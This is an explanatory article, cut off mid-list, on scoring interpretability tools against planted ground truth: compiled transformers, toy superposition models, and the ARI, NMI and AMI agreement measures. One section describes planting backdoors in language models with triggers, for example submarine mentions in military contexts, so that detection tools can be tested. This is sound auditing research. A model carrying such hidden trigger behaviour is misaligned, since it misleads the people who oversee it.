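# Scoring interpretability methods against planted ground truth: how agreement measures behave

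## Planted ground truth and how a tool's answer is compared with it

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by identifying which internal parts carry which information and which parts work together to produce a behavior. The field has many tools for this, but their answers are hard to check. Training adjusts a network's weights, often billions of numbers, until the outputs are good, but it leaves no record of what each weight is for. If a tool reports that a group of neurons tracks dates, a researcher has no known correct answer to compare that report with. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) argues that we cannot tell whether an interpretation of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, has succeeded unless we know what program the transformer has learned.

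Published analyses by human experts can serve as an answer key, but an unreliable one. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) graded an automated system against six published analyses of circuits. A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that researchers consider responsible for a behavior. One of the analyses labeled an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text) a "previous-token head". When Haklay and colleagues ran 150 ordinary text samples through the model, the head attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of cases. A tool that didn't give the head that label would have lost points, even though it may have been right.

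Researchers plant ground truth by building or training a known mechanism into a model. They then run the tool on the model and compare its answer with that mechanism. How much a good score means depends on how precisely they know the planted mechanism and how much of the tool's answer the comparison takes into account.

### Making the answer key

The smallest planted models are toy networks with features chosen in advance. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses one that represents 20 features with five neurons, where each feature is 0.7 times as important as the one before. Because there are more features than neurons, the network stores the features as overlapping directions in the five-dimensional space of its activations (the numbers its neurons output). This is called superposition, and it is the main reason that reading neurons one at a time works badly. *SynthSAEBench* (2026)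 scales this up to 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, and makes the features correlate, nest inside one another and fire at very unequal rates.

The tool tested on such models is usually the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each learned unit is called a latent. *Position* (2025) explains in its primer that the dictionary can hold more latents than the activations have dimensions, but only a handful may be nonzero for any one input. Without ground truth, an SAE can be graded on how well it reconstructs the activations, but better reconstruction doesn't always mean that it has learned the right features. *SynthSAEBench* found that one family of SAEs improved its reconstruction by exploiting interference between overlapping features, without learning the planted features. The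 planted ground truth consists of the features' directions and the strength of each feature in every sample. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, treats recovering the directions and recovering the strengths as separate tests.

Writing the program first gives a more exact answer key. Tracr is a compiler that turns programs in RASP, a small language designed around what transformers can do, into transformer weights. It traces the program into a graph of operations and works out which values each variable can take. It then translates each operation into an attention block or an MLP block (which processes each position separately), assigns the blocks to layers, and reserves a separate set of dimensions for every variable. One of Lindner and colleagues' examples computes, at each position in a sequence, what fraction of the tokens so far were "x". On the input x, a, c,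 x the right output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Of the compiled model's 14 dimensions, twelve hold the input encoding, one marks whether the token is "x", and one holds the answer. The first MLP layer writes the marker, the second attention layer averages it over the positions so far, and the remaining two layers do nothing, so a researcher knows where each step happens.

Writing RASP is slow work. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, collected 121 programs with their compiled transformers, and GPT-4-turbo managed only 57 of the 101 they tested it on, so they wrote many by hand. They put each program through five checks: it had to run, match an equivalent Python function on 1,000 inputs, pass Tracr's own validator, compile to weights, and still give the right outputs on the same 1,000 inputs as a transformer. (InterpBench also supplies a transformer and a ground-truth computation for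 each task, as *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) notes.)

Compiled models are unrealistic because their weights are far sparser and tidier than trained ones, and attempts to fix this tend to make the planted ground truth less exact. Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled sorting program into fewer dimensions by gradient descent. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, and the written program no longer described it exactly. The network appeared to have switched to encoding each token's target position as a single number, where the program had used one dimension per position.

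Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that a method able to interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, so failure on a compiled model would be informative even though success is not. Lindner and colleagues agree about success, calling such tests "a minimum bar rather than a full validation", but they allow that some methods may rely on features that only real models have. That seems the safer view, because SAEs are designed to undo superposition and an uncompressed Tracr model has no superposition.

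A third approach trains the network in the ordinary way, but on a task made up of separate subtasks. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) used one such task, multitask sparse parity, to study how networks acquire skills. Some input bits specify a subtask, and the network must determine whether the number of ones in that subtask's own small set of bits is odd or even. The designer controls how often each subtask comes up, which makes it easy to plant mechanisms of known rarity. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) recounts that when the frequencies follow a power law, the network learns the subtasks at different times, depending on how common they are. The weakness of this approach is that the researcher can only presume that the network splits its computation the same way the task is split.

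### The loss-kernel experiment

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) used a clean version of this third approach in *The Loss Kernel*. They trained one small two-layer transformer on both addition and division modulo 97, with a separate vocabulary for each operation. The planted truth is a two-way split of the inputs.

Their tool measures whether two inputs depend on the same weights. They perturb the trained weights many times, in ways that keep the overall loss low, and record the loss on every input each time. The loss kernel is the covariance of those losses,

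K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)],

where z and z′ are inputs, w is the perturbed weights and ℓ is the loss. If the two operations used entirely separate weights, nudging one set would tell you nothing about losses that depend on the other, and the covariance between an addition input and a division input would be zero. On 10,000 inputs, half from each operation, the cross-task covariances did sit in a narrow band around zero, and those within a task were much larger. A two-dimensional map of the inputs showed one cluster for addition and one for division, plus a small satellite for divisions with a dividend of zero, where the answer is always zero. In a separate analysis of how each input's average loss shifts under the perturbations, a single axis told the tasks apart with a ROC-AUC of 0.931, meaning that a randomly chosen pair of inputs, one from each task, falls in the right order along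 the axis about 93% of the time.

Adam and colleagues call the ground truth here only "partially known", and they doubt that deep networks generally keep their mechanisms in disjoint weights. The operations also share no tokens, so a tool that grouped inputs by vocabulary alone would produce the same two clusters. Such effects do occur with this method. In their work on image classifiers, Adam and colleagues recovered the inputs' labels perfectly from an untrained network. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the kernel can find a planted split, but weaker evidence that the split is between mechanisms.

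### Planting a behavior

The fourth approach uses model organisms, which are full language models deliberately given a known property so that researchers can test tools on them. Researchers usually plant the property by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of it. A planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger is called a backdoor. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes each of its planted quirks as a trigger plus a reaction. For example, one set of its models brings up submarines whenever the context is military. AuditBench is another collection of models with planted behaviors. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) formally sets out the two measurements needed to confirm a backdoor: how often the behavior appears with the trigger, and how often it appears without it. The second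 is needed because a model that shows the behavior on every input doesn't have a backdoor.

Here the researcher plants a behavior and leaves the mechanism to gradient descent, so the answer key is a description of the behavior ("mentions submarines in military contexts") rather than a list of weights. Szablewski and colleagues built 61 model organisms with seven training techniques and tuned them so that variants of the same quirk expressed it about equally often. The success of their interpretability tools still varied widely between variants. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of these organisms with the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words. It recovered the quirk better in organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A tool's score therefore depends partly on the organism it is tested on.

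### What a tool returns

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) and normalized mutual information (NMI), the two best-known scores for this kind of comparison, can only compare two partitions of the same items. A partition divides items into groups so that every item belongs to exactly one group. The items can be anything, and the groups don't need names.

Some tools already return partitions, so ARI and NMI apply to them directly. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) divides a network's neurons into modules twice, once by their wiring and once by how their activity correlates, and computes the ARI between the two divisions. Other tools partition the inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) scores how much each connection in a model contributes to each example, then clusters the examples with similar profiles,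 in the hope that each cluster relies on one mechanism. Grouping inputs explains little, though. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls clustering a "primitive form" of explanation and points out that it describes no causal mechanism.

Someone has to cut the output of a similarity measure, such as the loss kernel, into groups before comparing it with the planted answer, and this discards how close any two inputs were. The cut can also use information from the answer key. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much different tasks share neurons, cuts the result into four clusters, and scores them by ARI against four cognitive domains that people had labeled. It took the number of clusters from those labels. Rai and colleagues likewise fixed the number of clusters to the number of known variants in some of their tests, because their automatic rule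 split the data too finely. Fixing the number this way makes the task easier than it would be on an unfamiliar model, where the number of groups is unknown.

Circuits are less suited to partition-based measures such as ARI and NMI. A circuit is a subgraph made up of some of the model's components (the nodes) and some of the connections between them (the edges). Rai and colleagues compare two circuits by Jaccard similarity, the number of shared edges divided by the number that appear in either. To use ARI or NMI instead, one would partition all the model's edges into those inside the circuit and those outside. But these indices don't depend on which group is which. A tool that returned every edge outside the planted circuit and none inside it would get a perfect score, because it would produce the same partition as the key.

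A partition causes a second loss when one model contains several circuits, because circuits can overlap and the groups in a partition cannot. Rai and colleagues extracted a circuit from a mixture of arithmetic and a task about which object is in which box, and 28% of its edges also appeared in both of the circuits they found for the tasks separately. A partition has to assign each shared edge to one task or to a third group. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* warns that attention heads in one task and edges in another are not interchangeable, so a partition of heads cannot be compared with a partition of edges.

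An SAE returns a list of directions, which one could turn into a partition by assigning each planted feature to its most similar latent. But a latent that nearly coincides with a feature would then count the same as one that is only the closest of several poor matches. The number of latents also often differs from the number of planted features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a benchmark in which SAEs with 4,096 latents are scored against 16,384 planted features, so the average group would hold four features however well the SAE had done. Partitioning the inputs by their strongest latent avoids this problem but ignores every other latent that was active on the same input.

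Verbal descriptions are the furthest from a partition. The system that Haklay and colleagues tested returns groups of components and a description of what each group does. They scored the groups by finding the one-to-one pairing with the expert groups that put the most components in the right place, and scored the descriptions by having another language model match each to an expert's. ARI or NMI could replace the first step but not the second, because a tool that sorted the components correctly and described every group wrongly would still get a perfect score. Nor can these indices score a single sentence about a backdoored model, because it doesn't sort anything into groups.

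### The contingency table

ARI and NMI compare two partitions using a contingency table, which counts the items in each pairing of a planted group with a found group. *Curvature-Guided Sparsification for Graphs with Community Structure* (2026), a paper on clustering networks rather than on interpretability, writes n_ab for the number of items in both found group a and planted group b, and computes both scores from these counts. The scores depend only on the counts.

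The table below is a constructed example based on the loss-kernel experiment. Adam and colleagues did not split their map into groups or report ARI or NMI. The example assumes the map is split without error into the two clusters and the satellite. A dividend of zero should occur once in 97 divisions, or about 52 times in 5,000.

| Planted group | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Satellite | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
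| Addition | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Division | 0 | 4,948 | 52 | 5,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 4,948 | 52 | 10,000 |

Scoring even a table this tidy raises three difficulties. If the key listed zero dividends as a separate mechanism, a tool that missed it would misplace only 52 inputs in 10,000, and a score that counts inputs or pairs of inputs would barely change. Under the current two-way key, the satellite counts against the tool, although it probably reflects a real difference in how the network handles those inputs. And assigning each input by coin flip would agree with the key on about half of all pairs, so a raw agreement figure means little without a defined random baseline.

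## The case for counting pairs: the adjusted Rand index

A tool that sorts neurons into modules has no access to the researcher's labels for those modules. *Normalised Clustering Accuracy* (Gagolewski, 2024), a paper on evaluating clustering algorithms, gives an example with nine items. The key labels them 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 1, 1 and the algorithm labels them 3, 1, 1, 3, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3. No item has the same label in both lists, yet the two partitions are identical, with the same items in groups of five, three and one.

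Pair counting avoids this problem because it doesn't use the groups' names. For each pair of items, a researcher checks whether the two partitions agree on putting them in the same group or in different groups. This doesn't require deciding which group corresponds to which module, and it works even when the tool returns more or fewer groups than the key has. It also fits a question that interpretability researchers often ask, which is whether two parts of a network do the same job.

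### The Rand index

In 1971 William Rand proposed scoring two partitions by the share of pairs of items on which they agree. They agree on a pair if both put the two items together or both keep them apart. In a constructed example, ten neurons form two planted modules of five, and a tool gets four of the five right in each module.

| Planted module | Group 1 | Group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 5 |
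| B | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

A group of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, usually written C(n, 2), so ten neurons make 45 pairs. Each cell with four neurons holds six pairs and each cell with one neuron holds none, so 12 pairs are together in both partitions. The planted modules contain 20 pairs, so the tool separated eight of them. The tool's groups also contain 20 pairs, eight of which join neurons from different modules. The remaining 17 pairs are apart in both partitions. The Rand index (RI) is therefore (12 + 17)/45 = 29/45, or 0.64.

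The general formula uses four counts from the contingency table. As before, n_ab is the number of items in both found group a and planted group b. The sizes of those groups are n_a and n_b, and n is the total number of items.

- N = C(n, 2), all pairs
- P = Σ C(n_b, 2), pairs together in the key
- Q = Σ C(n_a, 2), pairs together in the tool's answer
- T = Σ C(n_ab, 2), pairs together in both

The two partitions disagree on P − T pairs that the tool wrongly separated and Q − T pairs that it wrongly joined, so

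RI = 1 − (P + Q − 2T)/N.

Most keys keep most pairs apart, so a tool can score high on this index by separating those pairs, even if it finds no modules. Suppose a network has 100 neurons in 20 planted modules of five, and a tool puts every neuron in its own group. The tool agrees with the key on 4,750 of the 4,950 pairs and gets an RI of 0.96. *Understanding the Adjusted Rand Index and Other Partition Comparison Indices* (Warrens and van der Hoef, 2022) makes the same point about clustering in general: pairs that neither partition joins largely determine the Rand index.

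### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Hubert and Arabie's adjustment, published in 1985, rescales the index so that random answers average 0 and a perfect answer gets 1:

(index − expected index) / (maximum index − expected index).

Calculating the expected value requires a null model, a rule for generating random answers. Hubert and Arabie's rule keeps the sizes of all the groups, in both the key and the tool's answer, and assigns items to them at random. (Other rules give other baselines.) After a shuffle, a pair has probability Q/N of landing in the same found group. The key joins P pairs, so on average PQ/N pairs are together in both partitions by chance.

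Because the shuffle leaves N, P and Q alone, only T varies, and the adjustment can work on T directly. RI reaches its maximum of 1 when T equals (P + Q)/2. Substituting these values gives the adjusted Rand index (ARI):

ARI = (T − PQ/N) / ((P + Q)/2 − PQ/N).

Written out in the table's counts, this is

ARI = [Σ C(n_ab, 2) − Σ C(n_a, 2) · Σ C(n_b, 2) / C(n, 2)] / [½(Σ C(n_a, 2) + Σ C(n_b, 2)) − Σ C(n_a, 2) · Σ C(n_b, 2) / C(n, 2)].

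For the ten neurons, PQ/N is 20 × 20/45, or 8.9. The ARI is (12 − 8.9)/(20 − 8.9) = 0.28.

The adjustment removes the credit a tool would get by chance. The tool that put each of the 100 neurons in its own group had an RI of 0.96, but its ARI is 0. A tool that puts every neuron in one group also gets 0. Warrens and van der Hoef list several methodologists, starting with Milligan and Cooper in 1986, who proposed ARI as the standard measure for cluster validation research.

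### Why 80% correct becomes 0.28

The score is only 0.28, even though eight of the ten neurons are in the right place, partly because a misplaced neuron affects nearly every pair it belongs to. The two misplaced neurons belong to 17 pairs between them, and the tool gets 16 of those wrong. (The exception is the pair they form with each other, which both partitions keep apart.) Misplacing 20% of the neurons therefore makes 36% of all pairs wrong. The score is also low because the index corrects for chance agreement. A random split into two fives agrees with the key on about 51% of pairs, which leaves 49 percentage points to gain, and the tool gained 14 of them.

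The figure of 80% also looks better than it is, because it has a chance level of its own. There are 252 ways to choose which five neurons go in group 1. If we name the groups in whichever way favors the tool, every one of those splits falls into one of three rows:

| Neurons placed correctly | Number of splits | RI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 of 10 | 50 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
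| 6 of 10 | 200 | 0.47 | −0.08 |

Every split places at least six neurons correctly, and about one in five random splits does at least as well as the tool. The average of the ARI column, weighted by the number of splits, is exactly 0, as Hubert and Arabie intended.

The same 80% scores slightly higher in a bigger network. With 100 neurons in two modules of 50, and 40 of each placed correctly, ARI is 0.35. Gagolewski notes that multiplying every count in the table by the same factor changes the score of an adjusted index. For two equal groups and many items, ARI approaches (2p − 1)², where p is the share placed correctly in each group. Placing 80% correctly then gives 0.36, and placing 90% correctly gives 0.64, a score that is easy to misread as "about two-thirds right".

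A negative ARI means that the tool's answer matches the key on fewer pairs than a random answer with the same group sizes would on average. It doesn't mean that the tool reversed the labels, because swapping the labels of a correct answer leaves the partition unchanged and the score at 1. In the ten-neuron example, −0.08 is the lowest possible score and also the one most random splits get. Gagolewski gives a larger case where an algorithm spreads each of three true groups evenly over three found groups and scores about −0.019. Random spreads are usually a little uneven, so a perfectly even one scores just below the chance average.

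Gagolewski considers negative values hard to interpret, particularly because the lowest possible value depends on the size of the table. One of the paper's reviewers disagreed and found it useful to know that an answer was worse than average. The disagreement probably matters little for judging an interpretability tool, because a score slightly below zero gives no evidence that the tool found anything, and how far below zero it falls is seldom informative.

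### Three uses in interpretability

An ARI score is only as meaningful as the partition used as the answer key. Of three recent interpretability papers that report ARI, one uses a planted key, one compares two partitions computed from the network, and one uses labels that people assigned.

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to decide whether a logical formula is true. Each formula is a list of clauses joined by "or". Each clause requires four particular inputs to be on, and no input appears in more than one clause. The planted key is the partition of inputs into clauses. To recover it, Kong and colleagues computed the Gram matrix of the first layer's weights, which measures how similarly the hidden neurons weight each pair of inputs. Inputs from the same clause should form a block of high values. They ran k-means, a standard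 clustering algorithm, on the matrix and compared the groups it produced with the clauses.

They report ARI alongside "pairwise agreement", which is their name for the Rand index. Their design shows why the adjustment is needed. In half of the experiment they held the network at eight neurons and varied the number of clauses, which changes the agreement expected by chance. By the formula above, a random grouping with the right group sizes would agree with the key on 68% of pairs for four clauses, 83% for eight and 95% for 32. Raw agreement could therefore rise with the number of clauses even if recovery did not improve, while the chance level of ARI would stay at 0.

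Kong and colleagues tested whether splitting each neuron into several sparser ones, without adding weights, would separate the clauses. Averaged over ten trials, the networks split along clause lines had higher agreement and higher ARI than the unsplit networks in every configuration. But the researchers used the clauses to decide which inputs each new neuron could receive, so k-means was partly recovering structure they had built in. The unsplit networks are a cleaner test of the clustering, and recovery improved as those networks got wider. A low score on a narrow network is still ambiguous, because the key describes the task, and a network that has to pack several clauses into each neuron may not contain groups that match the clauses.

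*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* trains networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons to steer an agent around small grid worlds, and penalizes long connections so that the neurons separate into modules. The networks have no planted ground truth, so a high ARI between the wiring-based and activity-based modules means only that the two groupings agree, and both could still be wrong.

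At the strongest penalty in the paper's comparison, averaged over ten runs in each of three environments, a standard algorithm for finding communities in networks reached an ARI of 0.383. The paper's own method reached 0.825. Much of that gap may be built in, though, because the method merges modules in whatever way most increases the sum of ARI and a measure of how isolated the modules are. The paper offers better evidence in a separate test: disabling one detected module in a network cut the agent's up and down moves by 95%. (The ARI formula printed in the paper also differs from the standard one and would be undefined for identical partitions, so the reported values presumably come from a standard implementation.)

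Without a key, it is also hard to tell which side of the comparison is wrong. Of two versions of the method, the simpler scored higher on ARI under a weak penalty (0.639 against 0.462) but lower under a strong one (0.724 against 0.834). The paper adopts the version that did better under strong penalties, and treats ARI as less reliable under weak ones because the activity-based modules are unclear there. That's reasonable, but it means discounting the score where it favored the other version. A planted partition would leave much less room for that kind of judgment.

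*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* uses a set of labels as its reference. The study covers 46 tasks in four domains: 20 in formal reasoning, nine each in physical and social reasoning, and eight in language. For each task, it estimates which neurons matter most by approximating how the answer would change if a neuron took the value it has on a slightly altered prompt. It keeps the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and averages the overlaps between tasks across six language models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. The resulting clusters had an ARI of 0.78 against the labels.

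Tasks in one domain share vocabulary, so a tool could group them better than chance without learning anything about the model's computation. To account for this, the study ran the same clustering on the similarity of the prompts. Sentence embeddings, which represent each prompt's meaning as a vector, scored 0.39, averaged word vectors 0.36, word counts 0.12, and the input embeddings of one of the tested models 0.04. Neuron overlap scored 0.78, well above all of them. Some of the 0.22 separating it from a perfect score could come from the labels rather than the tool, because the domains come from research on human brain networks, and the study describes its assignment of tasks to domains as hypotheses, many of which nobody has tested directly in people.

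### The weight of large groups

The main objection to ARI is that the number of pairs in a group grows with the square of its size, so a planted module ten times as large as another contains roughly a hundred times as many pairs. Warrens and van der Hoef show the effect on 336 proteins in eight known classes, which k-means sorted into four clusters. The largest class has 143 proteins, which is 43% of the items but accounts for 67% of the same-class pairs. Four of the eight classes, with 44 proteins in total, were not the main component of any cluster, yet the ARI computed from the published counts is 0.73.

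The loss-kernel table from the previous section is a more extreme case, with an ARI of 0.99 despite the extra satellite group. ARI is the same when the two partitions are swapped, so it would also be 0.99 if the key listed the satellite group and the tool missed it.

Even a moderate imbalance can matter. In the study of 46 tasks, formal reasoning accounts for 20 of the tasks but 190 of the 290 same-domain pairs. A clustering that merged all physical and social reasoning tasks into one group, kept language intact, and split one task off from formal reasoning to form the fourth group would have an ARI of 0.78, the same as the reported figure. This clustering is hypothetical, but it shows that an ARI of 0.78 alone cannot establish that the models separate physical from social reasoning. The study's direct measurements are better evidence of that separation. Physical reasoning tasks shared 12.7%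 of their top neurons with each other and 4.7% with tasks from other domains. For social reasoning, the figures were 8.6% and 3.0%.

Defenders of ARI can reply that large groups should count for more when the goal is to explain most of the model. A researcher who plans to divide a network into parts and study each one cares about the typical neuron, which sits in a large module. A tool that gets the large modules right but misses a few small ones has explained most of the network, so it deserves a high score.

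I think this reply justifies weighting a group in proportion to its size, but ARI weights it by roughly the square of its size. That is defensible only if pairs are the right unit because the researcher will use the answer to check whether two given components work together. This is plausible for a map of a network's modules, but much less so for a backdoor search, where the mechanism of interest may be tiny. Romano and colleagues accordingly recommend ARI for keys whose groups are large and similar in size, and an information-based score for keys with some small groups.

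Warrens and van der Hoef show that ARI can be broken down into two simpler quantities, each a weighted average over individual groups. The first averages the share of each planted group's pairs that the tool kept together, and the second averages the share of each found group's pairs that truly belong together. A researcher needs both. In the protein data, k-means put all five members of one small class in the same cluster, so that class scores 1 on the first. But the cluster also contains 18 members of a related class and two other proteins, so only 54% of its pairs truly belong together.

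## The case for measuring shared information: NMI and its corrections

ARI counts pairs of items, so it weights a planted group by roughly the square of its size. Scores based on information theory treat each item separately and measure how much knowing where the tool put an item reduces uncertainty about its planted group. Like ARI, they don't require matching found groups to planted ones.

### Entropy and mutual information

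The entropy of a partition is the average number of bits it takes to say which group an item is in, using the most efficient code. In the notation of the contingency table, the entropy of the key is

H(key) = −Σ (n_b/n) log₂(n_b/n),

and H(tool) is the same sum over the found groups. Two equal groups have an entropy of 1 bit and four equal groups have 2 bits. Unequal groups have less, because a guess that names the largest group is often right.

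Mutual information is the drop in the key's entropy once the tool's groups are known:

I = H(key) − H(key | tool) = Σ (n_ab/n) log₂(n · n_ab / (n_a · n_b)).

The remaining uncertainty, H(key | tool), is the entropy of the planted labels inside each found group, averaged with groups weighted by size. In the ten-neuron example, each found group holds four neurons from one module and one from the other. That leaves 0.72 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty per neuron, so I is 0.28 bits.

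The mutual information I can never exceed H(key) or H(tool), so dividing it by an average of the two gives a score between 0 and 1, the normalized mutual information (NMI). For the ten neurons, both entropies are 1 bit and NMI is 0.28. ARI is also 0.28, by coincidence. With 100 neurons and the same 80% placed correctly, ARI rises to 0.35 while NMI stays at 0.28, because NMI depends only on proportions.

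### Homogeneity, completeness and the choice of normalizer

A tool can go wrong by putting neurons from different modules in one group or by scattering one module over several groups. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, a paper on evaluating clustering in language processing, score the two errors separately:

- homogeneity = I / H(key), which is 1 when every found group contains members of one planted group only
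- completeness = I / H(tool), which is 1 when every planted group stays together in one found group

Rosenberg and Hirschberg's V-measure is the harmonic mean of homogeneity and completeness. It equals 2I / (H(key) + H(tool)), which is NMI normalized by the arithmetic mean of the two entropies. They also allow a weight that makes either homogeneity or completeness count for more.

The other common normalizers also combine homogeneity and completeness. Dividing the mutual information by the geometric mean of the two entropies gives the geometric mean of homogeneity and completeness. Dividing by the larger entropy gives the lower of the two scores, and dividing by the smaller entropy gives the higher.

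The choice can change which tool looks better. In a constructed example, 96 neurons form four planted modules of 24. The first tool finds four groups of 24, each with 21 neurons from one module and one from each of the other three. The second merges the modules in pairs, and the third splits every module in half.

| Tool's answer | Homogeneity | Completeness | NMI (maximum) | NMI (arithmetic) | NMI (geometric) | NMI (minimum) |
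|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron in eight misplaced | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Modules merged in pairs | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Modules split in half | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The tool that misplaced a few neurons scores higher than the one that merged the modules when the normalizer is the maximum, and lower with any of the other three. The minimum is a poor choice for judging tools because a tool can merge or split modules without lowering its score.

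A paper that reports "NMI" without naming the normalizer therefore leaves its score ambiguous. The Python library scikit-learn changed the default in its *normalized_mutual_info_score* function from the geometric to the arithmetic mean in version 0.22. The same script would score the merged modules at 0.71 before that update and 0.67 after it. The single-cell biology package scib offers six versions of NMI, four of which differ only in the normalizer. The arithmetic mean is the most common choice, but *Machine learning meets complex networks via coalescent embedding in the hyperbolic space* uses the geometric mean and also calls the result NMI. *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison* (Vinh, Epps and Bailey, 2010) recommends a distance equal to 1 minus NMI with the maximum as the normalizer.

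### What information scores add

The best argument for these scores is that they measure how much a researcher can learn about a mechanism from a tool's groups. This matters because someone who uses the tool on an unfamiliar model sees only the groups and wants to infer the mechanism behind them. In a test where the mechanism is known, homogeneity is the share of the uncertainty about the mechanism that the groups remove, while ARI has no such direct interpretation.

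Information scores also take account of where the errors went. Rosenberg and Hirschberg compare two ways of sorting 15 items from three classes into three groups of five. In both, each group has three items from its main class. In the first, the other two items come from two different classes, and in the second they come from the same class. A score that counts only correctly matched items is 60% for both. The V-measure is 0.14 for the first and 0.39 for the second, which seems right, because a group in the second case narrows an item down to two classes. (ARI also tells them apart, at 0.02 and 0.16, so this is an advantage over matching rather than over pair counting.)

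Reporting homogeneity and completeness side by side can expose errors that a single score hides. The previous section described a hypothetical clustering of 46 language-model tasks that merged physical with social reasoning and still had an ARI of 0.78. Its homogeneity (0.79) is lower than its completeness (0.92), which shows that the main problem was mixed groups. Warrens and van der Hoef's breakdown of ARI now offers much the same separation for pairs, although Rosenberg and Hirschberg wrote that no other measure allowed homogeneity and completeness to be analyzed separately. In this clustering, 93% of the pairs grouped together in the key stay together, but only 77% of the pairs the tool joined belong together.

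NMI differs from ARI most clearly in how much weight it gives each group. Formal reasoning has 43% of the 46 tasks and 66% of the same-domain pairs, but only 28% of the key's entropy. Language has 17% of the tasks, 10% of the pairs and 23% of the entropy. Rare labels take more bits to state, so a small group contributes more entropy per item than a large one. This fits Romano and colleagues' advice on keys with small groups, but they recommend the adjusted version of NMI because chance agreement can seriously inflate the plain score.

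### Adjusted mutual information

If 100 neurons belong to 20 planted modules of five, a tool that sorts them at random into 20 groups of five gets an average NMI of 0.50. Even the worst arrangement, in which every group contains five neurons from five different modules, scores 0.46, because knowing a neuron's group still rules out 15 of the 20 modules. If the neurons were instead in two modules of 50, random groups of the same sizes would average less than 0.01.

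The extreme case is the tool from the previous section that puts every neuron in its own group. It has found nothing, but each group has only one neuron and therefore one label, so homogeneity is 1. On the 20-module key, its NMI is 0.79 with the arithmetic mean, 0.81 with the geometric mean, 0.65 with the maximum and a perfect 1 with the minimum.

Several researchers have documented this preference for finely divided answers in clustering. *Proof of biased behavior of Normalized Mutual Information* derives it mathematically and finds it strongest when an algorithm returns more groups than the key has. In *Correction for Closeness*, Amelio and Pizzuti (2016) propose an adjustment for it. Lai and Nardini report that an earlier fix, relative NMI, was itself biased.

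The standard fix is adjusted mutual information (AMI), which Vinh and colleagues developed. It uses the same null model and rescaling as ARI, with E[I] standing for the average mutual information over all shuffles:

AMI = (I − E[I]) / (avg(H(key), H(tool)) − E[I]),

where avg is again one of the four normalizers. For the ten neurons, E[I] comes from the 252 possible splits listed in the previous section. Two of them share 1 bit with the key, 50 share 0.28 bits and 200 share 0.03 bits, for an average of 0.086. The AMI is (0.278 − 0.086)/(1 − 0.086), or 0.21. Lazarenko and Bonald (2021), in *Pairwise Adjusted Mutual Information*, prove that the adjusted information is zero whenever a tool puts all items in one group or each item in its own. In both cases shuffling changes nothing, so the tool does exactly as well as chance.

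AMI is slow to compute on large problems with many groups. Klede, Schwinn and colleagues (2023), in *FastAMI*, found that the exact calculation on 5,000 items took nearly 100 times longer with 4,500 groups than with 500. They note that many authors use unadjusted NMI instead for this reason. This is unfortunate because NMI is most misleading when there are many small groups.

Two approximations make AMI faster to compute. Lazarenko and Bonald average only over shuffles that swap two items. They ranked ten clustering algorithms on each of 79 datasets, once with full AMI and once with their approximation, and the two rankings had a correlation above 0.95 on 65 of the datasets. But swapping two items leaves most of the tool's answer unchanged, so the baseline is too high. Klede and colleagues found that the resulting scores are systematically lower than true AMI and can't be compared with published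 values. Their method estimates the average over all shuffles by random sampling, to whatever precision the user sets, and looks like the better substitute.

AMI can also favor some group sizes over others when a researcher compares several tools with one key. Random answers average 0 whatever their group sizes, but their scores vary more for some sizes than for others, so the best of several random answers is more likely to have those sizes. (Klede and colleagues describe this bias inconsistently, once as favoring larger groups and once as favoring more groups.) The proposed remedy, standardized mutual information, divides I − E[I] by the standard deviation of I over shuffles. Its proponents advise using it to compare more than three answers when the contingency table averages fewer than five items per cell, as does the 20-by-20 table above, which averages 0.25.

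### The cost of describing the table

AMI calculates the chance contribution and subtracts it. Newman, Cantwell and Young (2019), in *Improved mutual information measure for classification and community detection*, traced this contribution to a term that the usual formula omits.

Suppose Alice has both the key and the tool's answer, and Bob has only the tool's answer. Mutual information is meant to measure how many bits Alice saves when sending Bob the key if she relies on the answer he already has. But Bob can't use the tool's groups until he knows how they relate to the planted ones. Alice has to send him the contingency table first, and the usual formula leaves out the bits needed to send it.

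The ten neurons are few enough to count everything exactly:

1. If Bob has nothing, Alice must pick out one of 252 possible keys, which takes 7.98 bits.
2. If Bob has the tool's groups and the table, he knows that each group contains exactly one stray neuron. That leaves 5 × 5 = 25 possible keys, or 4.64 bits, so Alice saves 3.33 bits.
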